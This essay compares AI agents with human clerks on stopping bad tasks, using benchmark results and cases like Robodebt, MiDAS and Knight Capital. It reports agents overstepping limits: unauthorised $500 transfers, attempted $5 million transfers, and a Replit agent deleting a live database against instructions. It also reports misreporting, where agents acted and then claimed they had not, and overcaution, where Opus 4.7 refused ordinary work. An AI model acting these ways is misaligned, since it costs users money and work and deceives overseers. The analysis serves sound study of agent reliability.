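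Better models may still be better at stopping. Completing these tasks is a narrow measure of ability, and the two top scores belong to leading models of their time. Current agents could also score higher than 59.5%, because the test doesn't cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all came later.

The scores are also rough because each model attempted each task once, and the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. When the researchers ran GPT-5.5 three times, its result changed between runs on 16% of the tasks it should have declined. Language models generated the tasks, though three people who reviewed 100 pairs judged between 94% and 98% of them well designed. More important for the comparison with clerks, no people took the test. Some tasks may be hard for anyone, and Liu and colleagues list a human baseline as future work.

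### Stopping too late, or not at all

In one of their examples, a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. An agent can safely search for the new seat first, because a search changes nothing, but cancelling gives up the ticket. The agents cancelled first and found no suitable replacement, so the traveller had neither flight. They reported that the rebooking had failed. In a similar task with contradictory rebooking conditions, seven models cancelled before mentioning the contradiction.

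The final report was honest but came too late to help. An agent in the invoice office could make the same mistake by changing a supplier's bank details, paying the bill and only then noting that the new account is in another country. A pause can prevent a loss only if it comes before the step that nobody can undo.

Liu and colleagues traced 1,637 attempts at tasks that the agent should have declined because of a problem that only came to light during the work. The agents correctly declined in 62.6% of the attempts, and they rarely acted too early. In 74% of the failures, a tool's output had already shown the sign of trouble, and the agent went ahead anyway. In another 23%, the agent never came across the sign. Giving the office's agent access to more records would help with signs it misses but not with signs it ignores, since it could look up the old account number, find that it differs and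 still pay.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool they needed for verification was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million by bank transfer, and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. Overall, the agents refused or asked a question about as often when a task would change something (63%) as when it only asked for information (62%), whereas a good clerk would presumably take more care over a payment than over a report.

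Other agents relied on a check that didn't cover the problem. One task asked for a report on a user's heart rate and movements, and the location records put the user in two places about seven kilometres apart within ten minutes, too far for someone on foot. None of the models the researchers examined detected the conflict. Some called a verification tool that compared only the times, got a positive answer and reported the data as sound. The same could happen with an invoice that matches its purchase order but asks for payment to the wrong account.

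In 115 (2.6%) of the attempts where the agent should have declined, it acted anyway and then told the user that it had not. This was rare, but a manager who read only the agent's messages would believe the money had not left the account.

Failures to hold back also happen outside simulations: in June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

### Telling or training an agent to stop

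Köbis and colleagues tested whether telling an agent to be honest reduces cheating. They used three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting under any circumstances. They put each message either in the developer's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The messages generally reduced cheating, and the ban at the end of the request worked best. General appeals to honesty did less, especially with models newer than GPT-4. An explicit ban suits an office that knows which misdeed to forbid, but it is less useful against a scheme nobody has thought of, which is where a clerk's conscience would be most valuable.

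Liu and colleagues did something similar for their tasks. In their stricter instruction, they told the agent to check that the request was clear, consistent and achievable, to take particular care with irreversible actions, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. They wrote it knowing which problems the test contained, so its effect is probably close to the most that a paragraph of instructions can achieve.

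| Model | Instruction | Tasks rightly done | Tasks rightly declined | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Usual | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Stricter | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Usual | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Stricter | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Usual | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Stricter | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% |

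The instruction helped the two reckless models a great deal. Gemini 3 Flash scored above 59.5%, the best score in the main test. Opus 4.7 was already cautious and did worse overall with the instruction because it refused so much ordinary work. A company therefore can't assume that a warning will have the same effect on different agents.

The other possible explanation is how developers train the models. Restraint differs a lot between models of similar skill, which suggests that training plays some part. But developers don't always train models towards restraint. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was readier to act than its predecessor, V3.2, and hardly any better at telling good tasks from bad. Liu and colleagues think this is the result to expect if training rewards action.

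The company can also block actions without relying on the model, for example by having the payment software block payments to changed accounts. Liu and colleagues describe a broader version, proposed by Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint between the agent and its tools blocks an action if a detail is missing, a fact is unverified, or the agent lacks the authority. The checkpoint then sends the case back for a question or a further check, or passes it to someone else. This would restore much of the hesitation that people can write down as rules. The clerks' question about goods that look odd for the department is harder to turn into a rule, because "odd" depends on what that department usually buys and what the clerk knows about it.

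### When an agent stops too often

A fair test must also count unnecessary stops, because an agent that asks about every invoice is useless. Liu and colleagues separate an agent's judgment from its caution with two measures from signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people distinguish signals from noise. Both measures use the hit rate, the share of bad tasks on which the agent stops, and the false-alarm rate, the share of good tasks on which it stops. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero.

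d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher d′ means that the agent is better at telling bad tasks from good ones. A c above zero means that it leans towards acting, and a c below zero that it leans towards stopping. With the stricter instruction, c for Opus 4.7 fell from 0.01 to −0.65 while d′ rose only from 1.73 to 1.77, so the agent became more cautious but only slightly better at telling bad tasks from good ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90 as c fell, so that model became both more cautious and better at telling them apart.

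A small shift of this kind can cause many needless stops in the invoice office, because nearly all invoices are fine. Suppose 10 of the day's 1,000 invoices warrant a question, and the agent behaves as Opus 4.7 did in the test. It stopped on 18.8% of the good tasks under its usual instructions and on 40.7% under the stricter ones.

| | Usual instructions | Stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad invoices stopped, out of 10 | about 8 | about 9 |
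| Good invoices stopped, out of 990 | 186 | 403 |

Each day, the stricter instructions catch roughly one more bad invoice and add 217 needless questions. If each question takes a person five minutes, that is 18 extra hours of work a day. That could still be worthwhile if the bad invoice is large enough. The real number of false alarms would probably be much lower, since routine invoices are simpler than tasks designed to test an agent's judgment. But with so many needless questions for each bad invoice caught, a company may be tempted to loosen the instructions again. An office that sends hundreds of harmless questions to one person also can't count on careful answers, which is a limit of approval steps in general.

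Clerks face the same trade-off, but they resolve most of their doubts without a formal stop. A clerk glances at last month's invoice or asks a colleague across the desk, and has an answer in seconds. An agent that can search old invoices could resolve many of its doubts the same way, so the company should count these searches separately from questions that take up a person's time.

### People carry on too

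Some of the case for clerks depends on an ideal clerk who always stops when something is wrong. In the die-roll experiment, 42% of people carried out an instruction to cheat as much as possible, for strangers and for a small bonus. In the Boston hospitals, nobody stopped 67 of the doctors' 130 ordering errors. The Banking Protocol exists because customers often don't hesitate when they should. If the office's clerks phone suppliers about only half of the changed bank details, an agent that stops at 60% of them would be an improvement.

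People also fail, but in the one direct comparison they refused openly dishonest instructions far more often than agents did. A clerk who refuses also knows what the manager asked for. The manager can try another clerk, but the first is now a witness, and the prospect of creating one may deter the manager from asking at all. An agent that refuses might leave a record of the request, which would have the same effect if someone other than the manager reads it.

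The evidence doesn't show whether agents or people are better at stopping when there is reason to doubt a fact or an instruction. The 48% of ordering errors that hospital staff intercepted can't be fairly compared with the 59.1% of bad tasks that agents declined, because the hospital errors were real and often hidden among thousands of correct orders, while half of the agents' tasks had something wrong with them. Nurses could also use their knowledge of the patient, which no simulated task supplied.

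### Comparing people and agents on the same cases

A direct comparison would have to give the same invoices to experienced clerks and the agent. The company could do this before it lets the agent pay anything. Clerks would work as usual, and the agent would process a copy of each invoice without access to the bank. Most of the invoices should be ordinary, because people who expect a trap in every second invoice will check more carefully than they normally do, and the agent may too.

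Clerks should be free to use their phones and talk to one another, because seating them alone with a stack of invoices would remove the tacit checks the experiment is supposed to measure. The agent should have the same records and contacts it would have in real use. If the clerks then do better because they know that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, that counts as an advantage of the manual process, and the company can ask whether it could give the agent the same information.

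To score the test, the company should record for each invoice whether there was a reason to stop, whether the clerk or the agent stopped before the money would have left, how long the answer took, and how much the company would have lost. It should report results separately for doubts about facts, doubts about instructions and moral reluctance. Moral reluctance is awkward to test because somebody in authority has to make an improper request and the clerk has to believe the request is real. The agent should see each case several times because GPT-5.5 often changed its response. Several clerks should also see each case, because one unusually careful person could make the whole office look good.

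To distinguish a clerk who stops at 50% of bad invoices from an agent that stops at 60%, such a study would need roughly 390 bad invoices for each, with the usual statistical safeguards. If one invoice in 100 is bad, collecting 390 takes 39,000 invoices, or 39 days of the office's work at the old volume. Planting some realistic fakes would shorten the wait. Frauds that happen once a year and cause large losses would hardly appear in such a sample, so the company would have to plant those.

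## How many cases one error reaches

When nobody stops a wrong payment, the loss depends partly on how many more like it follow. Some errors happen once, such as a mistyped digit. Others come from a misunderstanding and repeat until someone corrects it. For those, the count is:

wrong cases = cases per day × share affected × detection time in days

The share affected is the fraction of cases the misunderstanding applies to. Detection time runs from the first wrong case until someone stops the error, including any delay after it is noticed.

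### A misread tax rule

Suppose a tax rule covers 4% of the office's invoices, and whoever handles them misreads it for five days.

| | Invoices a day | Wrong payments in five days | Time until 20 payments are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk | 100 | 20 | 5 days |
| Agent, same volume | 1,000 | 200 | Half a day |
| Agent, full volume | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2.4 hours |

The company would have to stop the agent's error within half a day, or within 2.4 hours at full volume, to keep it from doing more damage than the clerk's. A manager who checks the payments each evening could be too late in either case.

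The comparison assumes that the other nine clerks read the rule correctly. If a misprint in the office manual misled all ten, they would also make 200 wrong payments in five days. But if even one of them read the rule correctly, that clerk might ask why a colleague's tax figures looked different.

Someone may also notice a larger error sooner, because 40 wrongly paid suppliers a day will complain more than four will. But suppliers who were overpaid may never complain, and the others can't complain until they see the payment. If that takes three days, one clerk will have made 12 wrong payments before the first call, and the agent at full volume will have made 600.

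The company could check a random sample instead of waiting for complaints. With 4% of invoices affected, the chance that a sample of n invoices contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, which passes 95% at 74 invoices. To have that chance of finding the error within 500 invoices, during which the agent makes 20 wrong payments at either speed, a reviewer would have to check 74 of every 500. That is 148 checks a day at the old volume and 740 at full volume. If a check takes as long as the original work did, 740 checks a day would take more than seven clerks.

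A reviewer could save work by checking only a few invoices from each tax category, because an agent that misreads a rule will probably get most of the invoices under that rule wrong. But the reviewer has to know the correct rule. A reviewer who learned it from the same faulty manual as the agent would approve every incorrect invoice.

### Errors that build up over steps

A case can also go wrong at any of several steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability r, then:

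chance that the whole case is right = rⁿ

If each step is 99% reliable, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 50-step task 61%. The office's agent gets 99.5% of invoices right, so each of its five steps would need to be about 99.9% reliable. A step such as matching an invoice to its order may involve several tool calls. If an invoice takes 20 calls, each has to work about 99.975% of the time.

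The formula assumes that every step is necessary, that failures are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Corrections make a large difference:

| Share of mistakes the agent corrects | 20 steps succeed | 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 61% |
| Half | 90% | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 95% |

An agent can still succeed at a long task if it can see that something went wrong while the mistake is still reversible. If it searches for a purchase order under a misspelled name, it gets no result and can search again. But if it pays the wrong supplier, it gets the same confirmation it would get for paying the right one.

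Failures often aren't independent either. In an extreme case, 1% of invoices are illegible, every step fails on those, and no step fails on the rest. Each step is still 99% reliable on average, and 99% of invoices come out right even after 50 steps. When failures are concentrated in the same difficult cases, the formula underestimates how many cases succeed.

Dependence can still make a bad case worse. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, described asking Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works on a computer's files, to move files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. Each later command then renamed a file to the missing folder's name, overwriting the previous file. These later steps caused the harm, though they would have been correct if the folder had existed.

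### When one agent's output is another's input

Suppose the company splits its agent into three. One agent reads invoices and fills in a form, another matches the form to a purchase order, and a third pays. A supplier sends a second copy of an old invoice with "COPY" stamped across it. The form has no field for a stamp, so the reading agent leaves it out. The matching agent finds a genuine order at the right price, and the paying agent receives an approved form. The company pays twice, although two of the three agents did their jobs correctly with the information they had.

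Only one of the three agents saw the invoice itself, so a payment record showing that all three handled it could be mistaken for evidence of three checks. Giving the later agents the original document would help, as would comparing it with something the reading agent did not produce, such as the bank's record of past payments.

An error can also outlast its cause. If the reading agent saves a wrong account number to the supplier database, later payments to that supplier will go to the wrong account even after the company repairs the agent. To stop the error, someone also has to find and correct what the agent stored.

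### Robodebt

Official findings describe what happened when three earlier automated systems repeated an error at scale. None of them was an agent.

Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. A discrepancy did not prove an overpayment, so compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. They chose the files with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment, according to the official overview, reposted on the blog barnoldlaw (2023). They checked each file, contacted the person and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to give details.

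Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the officer from most cases. It began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in September 2016. According to the inquiry's account, reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, recipients now had to explain the discrepancy themselves, online. If they didn't, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the result as their income in each fortnight.

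Averaging income over the year produces false debts for anyone with uneven earnings. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The average makes it look as if the person earned A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed. An officer who phoned the person or the employer could have corrected the error.

Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of a Senate committee's report, puts the new volume at about 20,000 letters a week, which had previously been a year's workload. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), the department expected to make about 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, 39 times the old number.

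The inquiry found that the pilot results pointed to probably inaccurate debts in 60% of the planned interventions. If each letter counts as one intervention, that would be about 12,000 such debts a week.

The larger volume also changed the mix of cases. Officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files for each year, and the inquiry thought those had probably yielded most of the real overpayments. The automated system then worked through hundreds of thousands of weaker cases. A company that uses an agent's spare capacity on cases people used to skip could see the same change, so it can't assume that the share of cases affected will stay constant as volume grows.

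People noticed the problem with Robodebt years before the scheme ended. There were warning signs in the pilot, and newspapers were reporting false debts by the end of 2016. In January 2017, a whistleblower at the agency said that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. The Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says the scheme ended only in 2020, after a court had found it unlawful.

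The inquiry blamed much of the delay on the people in charge, who measured success by the number of reviews and the amount saved. Officials also concealed information from the Ombudsman. Software that spotted errors faster would not have helped much, because no one was willing to act on them.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped having people judge whether a claimant had lied when it introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When the system found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* that claimants who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 on paper, were found by default to have committed intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also said that the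 false information was unintentional.

In its later steps, the system treated that finding as settled. It sent a notice, demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize tax refunds. Patti Jo Cahoo, who said she had not known about the questionnaire, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

Before MiDAS, staff had hesitated to find fraud. A consulting firm, CSG, told the agency to reverse a culture in which employees considered such findings too punitive. But CSG recommended that an examiner review the system's decisions, rather than full automation.

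The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a review of 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty.

| How the agency first decided | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 70% were reversed. Other published figures cover smaller batches. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a 93% reversal rate from an early review of some of the cases, while the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave 47.5% for a later batch. In most of the reversals in the final review, people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat.

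The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't prove that investigators halved the error rate, because the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. An error rate of 44% is still poor, and one reason may be that staff could use the same decision rules as the computer. A person who has to apply a faulty rule will repeat its error, though more slowly.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after 22 months. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later wrote that the director did so because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

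Complaints may have been slow to arrive because the harm took time to appear. According to the appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw), the four remaining claimants lost refunds, wages or new benefits only months or years after the findings. (The court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors without deciding whether the notices were lawful.) If an invoice agent underpaid a tax that the company settles once a year, the company might not notice for months either.

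### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, took 45 minutes to stop its error on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, reconstructs what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete out of this function, and did not retest it. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. When certain orders reached that server on 1 August, they activated the old function, which kept sending smaller orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete. Another part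 of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the software sending the smaller orders.

The system made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the error lasted.

The SEC names checks that Knight lacked. No second technician reviewed the installation, and nothing halted trading automatically when the firm's exposure grew too large. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could stop orders. The SEC does not name a human step that Knight had recently removed, because computers had been routing these orders for years. A trader working by hand would presumably have stopped when an order was full.

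Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. Nobody acted on these warnings, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw the positions grow on a monitoring screen that lagged behind events and did not display the limits. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there as well.

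### What carries over to agents

Even a slow error can do great damage if it lasts long enough. The agency in Michigan later reversed about 34,000 findings that the computer had made alone. That is only about 50 a day, but the error lasted 22 months. Knight's error lasted less than an hour, but its system was making nearly 90,000 trades a minute. An agent in an office falls somewhere between these cases, so the company has to consider both how fast it works and how long an error could last.

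Replacing people with agents doesn't remove the management failures either. An agent's warnings are useless if they go to a mailbox nobody reads, and a manager with a savings target may not want to hear them.

The software itself is less comparable to an agent. All three systems followed fixed rules, so the same input gave the same error every time. An agent may apply a rule correctly one day and wrongly the next. It would then make fewer wrong payments than the formula predicts, but the remaining errors would be harder to trace to a cause. An agent might also notice an absurd result and ask about it, which MiDAS could not do. But it can take an action that nobody programmed. The three systems are famous failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often automation goes wrong.

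Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, reported one such unprogrammed action on social media in July 2025. He said a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

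The formula doesn't describe this kind of error well, because one command can reach every record at once. Detection time hardly matters when all the damage happens in the first second. A saved copy that the agent had not destroyed limited the loss. A person who believed the agent's message might not have tried to use it.

### Do limits and undo cap the damage?

Defenders of agents can reply that these losses came from poor engineering. The Government of Canada offers two principles for avoiding them, bounded autonomy and recoverability. Bounded autonomy means putting tight limits on an agent, including how fast it can act, and making its access read-only by default where possible. For recoverability, the stop mechanism should be outside the agent, and the agent shouldn't be able to change the log of its actions.

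The Canadian guide illustrates this with an agent that drafts replies to service requests. During a surge in demand, it starts causing requests to be closed before staff have finished them. Its designers anticipated this, so the agent pauses automatically and alerts the team. Almost nothing is lost, because staff can reopen the affected requests with a step they tested beforehand.

Invoices are harder, and each safeguard covers only part of the problem.

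A **rate limit** lowers the number of cases the agent handles per day. To hold the misread tax rule to 20 wrong payments in five days, the company would have to limit the agent to 100 invoices a day, the work of one clerk, which would remove most of the reason for using it. A limit works much better against a sudden surge in activity, as at Knight, where a cap on total exposure could have stopped trading early. The misread rule causes no surge, because the agent pays the usual number of invoices and gets some wrong.

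In a **staged release**, the agent starts on a small share of the work. At 5% of the old volume, it would handle 50 invoices a day and make 10 wrong payments in five days. A staged release catches an error only if it appears during the trial. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the orders that set off the fault did not arrive until the new trading programme began on 1 August. Similarly, a trial in October would miss an error caused by a tax rule that changes in January. The Robodebt pilot exposed the fault, but the scheme launched anyway, so a trial also needs someone to decide in advance which result would cancel the launch.

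Logs don't prevent errors, but they can make them much easier to repair. If the agent records which rule it applied, the company can list every affected invoice in minutes and correct the instruction once. Finding the same mistake in ten clerks' files would take longer. But the company can't always tell from a log which cases are wrong. Michigan, for example, finished its review two years after it switched off the automatic findings.

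**Undo** depends on what the agent did:

| What went wrong | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|
| A regular supplier received too much | Usually, by deducting it from the next bill |
| The agent deleted supplier records | Yes, if the agent had no access to the backup |
| Money went to a criminal's account | Often not, once the criminal has moved it |
| The agent emailed one supplier's prices to a rival | No, because the rival has read them |
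| A small supplier went unpaid and closed | No, even if the money arrives later |

The public schemes caused losses of this last kind. Australia's government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, but a refund cannot make up for years of being treated as a cheat, or for a death. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them, though it did not say how far the debts had contributed.

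Where a full undo isn't possible, the Canadian guide recommends previews, human approval and ways to correct the result. It also calls for a legal review to identify uses for which an agent would then be inappropriate. For payments, the company has a simpler option, which is to wait. If every payment sits in a queue before it leaves the bank, the ones that have already gone number:

payments gone = cases per day × share affected × (detection time − waiting time)

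At the old volume, the misread rule causes 200 wrong payments to go out in five days. A one-day wait reduces that to 160, and a five-day wait reduces it to zero. Many suppliers give their customers 30 days to pay, so the company could often wait five days and still pay on time. It would still need a faster route for urgent bills, and fraudsters would exploit that route by marking their bills urgent.

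The queue helps only if someone finds the error before the wait ends. The Canadian guide suggests that experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results, which could reveal a rule the agent has misread without setting off an alarm. It also mentions measuring the time to pause, the time to fix and the number of affected cases. The company could practice by planting an error in a test copy of the system and timing how long staff take to stop it.

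Repairs need people too. If 1,000 wrong payments have gone out and each takes a 15-minute phone call to sort out, the repair takes 250 hours, or about 30 working days for one clerk. The company in the example has replaced all ten of its clerks, so it would first have to find someone who knows the suppliers.

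## Whether agents' errors cluster more than people's

An error rate of 0.5% doesn't show whether the agent's mistakes are spread over many days or concentrated in a few. That depends on how strongly the mistakes are correlated. The company also needs to know whether the clerks' mistakes were less correlated.

### What correlation does to a day's errors

For n invoices with an error rate of p, the average number of wrong payments is np. How far the count strays from that average depends on r, the correlation between errors on any two invoices. If r is 0, an error on one invoice makes an error on another no more likely. If r is 1, either every invoice is right or every invoice is wrong. The variance of the count is:

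variance = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The part before the brackets is the variance if errors were independent. The part in brackets accounts for pairs of invoices going wrong together. Each invoice can be paired with n − 1 others, so with 1,000 invoices the formula multiplies r by 999, and even a small r can greatly increase the variance.

If r is 0.05, an assumed value, then once the agent has got one invoice wrong, the chance that any other is also wrong rises from 0.5% to about 5.5%. For the clerks, the assumption is that each one's errors are correlated at 0.05 with that clerk's other errors and not at all with anyone else's. A clerk who is tired or has misread a rule makes several mistakes, while the other nine work as usual. The formula then gives each clerk's 100 invoices a variance of 5.9, and the ten variances add up to 58.9. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance,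 is roughly how far a day's count tends to fall from the average.

| | Ten clerks | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices a day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average errors a day | 10 | 5 |
| Standard deviation if r = 0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation if r = 0.05 | 7.7 | 15.9 |

On average, the agent makes half as many mistakes a day as the clerks, but the spread of its daily counts is twice as wide. One pattern that fits its figures is ten days without a mistake followed by one with about 55. The clerks could reach 55 only if nearly all of them had a bad day at once, which would almost never happen if their mistakes are independent.

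The company can ignore clustering if every wrong payment costs about the same and it can afford them all. Over 250 working days, the agent makes about 1,250 errors and the clerks make 2,500. The agent would have to have twice as many bad days as expected to make as many errors as the clerks.

Bad days matter more when the company can correct only so many errors at a time. If staff can repair 20 wrong payments a day, they can usually keep up with the clerks' errors, but the agent's bad day leaves 35 unrepaired. Bad days also matter more when losses grow faster than the number of errors, for example because the company runs short of cash or several suppliers stop deliveries in the same week. If doubling the number of errors quadruples the loss, the average loss is proportional to the variance plus the square of the average number of errors, which is 159 for the clerks and 278 for the agent.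 The agent's average loss is therefore 75% higher, even though it makes half as many errors.

All of this depends on r. If the agent's r were 0.011 instead of 0.05, its standard deviation would be the same as the clerks'. The company can estimate r from a trial by rearranging the formula:

r ≈ [observed variance ÷ np(1 − p) − 1] ÷ (n − 1)

If the agent averages five errors a day with a variance of 30, r is about 0.005. But a trial can easily be too short to show clustering. If all the agent's errors fell on one day in 200, a 60-day trial would have a 74% chance of recording no errors.

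### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A company might divide its invoices among several models so that their errors are spread out as the clerks' were. That works only if the models make mistakes on different kinds of invoice. If they all misread the same tax rule, their errors will still cluster on days when many invoices depend on that rule.

Researchers have looked for shared mistakes by giving many models the same questions. The results indicate whether a second model is likely to avoid the first one's mistakes, but they don't estimate r, which compares different invoices handled by one agent.

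*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

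Models from the same developer agreed only slightly more often. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer added about two percentage points on Helm and seven on the second dataset. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different developers and designs. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. A company that buys models from two suppliers could therefore still get much the same errors from both.

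A test of legal knowledge produced even closer agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Questions without options can reveal the size and direction of an error too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which small models estimated unknown quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. For k estimates with correlation ρ, the number of independent estimates that would be equally useful is:

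effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.591, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of further models would raise that above 1.7.

Forecasts give a similar picture, with more reasons for caution. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of events in 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula above, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro puts it at about 1.3.)

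The events had already happened, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro marked 27.1% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models answered them correctly and with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78 instead of 0.77, so such obvious leaks don't explain the result.

The way Spiro measured error is a bigger problem. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who know nothing and always answer close to 50% will both be about 0.5 too low when the event happens and about 0.5 too high when it doesn't. Their errors will be almost perfectly correlated, even though neither influenced the other and they share no false belief. Some of the 0.77 must come from this effect.

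### Hard questions make everyone err

The same difficulty affects most measures of shared error. Suppose 80 of 100 invoices are easy and two agents always get them right. The other 20 are blurred scans, and each agent gets half of those wrong, independently of the other. Each agent has an overall error rate of 10%, so an analyst who knew only those rates would expect both to be wrong on 1% of invoices, but they are both wrong on 5%. The analyst might conclude that the agents think alike, when the extra overlap arises only because some invoices are harder to read than others.

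Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. Monoculture means many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The three researchers reanalysed Helm and a larger version of the second dataset with a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They then looked for agreement beyond what these would produce. Once they allowed for difficulty, the correlations shrank a great deal, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

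The method can also hide real monoculture, because it judges a question hard if many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated, because every blind spot they shared looked like a hard question. The correlation between them appeared when the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. The researchers also proved that a flexible enough account of ability and difficulty can explain away any correlation. They concluded that the second dataset does contain some monoculture, because the models formed clusters that seemed to follow who had made them and how. They could not decide whether Helm does too.

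Other features of a test can also inflate agreement. Some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares each pair's shared errors with how often other models choose the same wrong option. The answer key may also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests flawed questions as one possible reason why models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some confident errors in a test of 46 questions. In the test of estimates, an audit of the key flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the average errors only slightly.

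If every model misreads blurred scans, clerks may misread them too, so a high correlation between models' errors doesn't prove that models are more alike than people. But a second agent that fails on the same invoices as the first is a poor check, and the company loses the same amount whether the cause is blurred scans or similar training. The cause does affect the remedy, since a better scanner would fix only the errors caused by blurred scans.

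### Whether people's errors spread out

People disagree with one another. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe audits in which many professionals judged the same cases separately. Underwriters at an insurance company set prices for the same risk that differed widely, and by far more than its executives had expected. American judges gave very different sentences for the same hypothetical crimes.

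Disagreement of this kind doesn't mean that people's errors are independent, because people can be scattered around an average that is itself wrong. For numerical judgments, the two parts add up:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of individual errors around that average. Suppose clerks overestimate the value of a damaged delivery by $50 on average, with noise of $100. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces the noise to about $32 but leaves the bias at $50.

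The office doesn't average its clerks' decisions either, since one clerk handles each invoice. Overpaying one supplier doesn't cancel out underpaying another. The only advantage of ten noisy clerks is that their mistakes are less likely to happen together.

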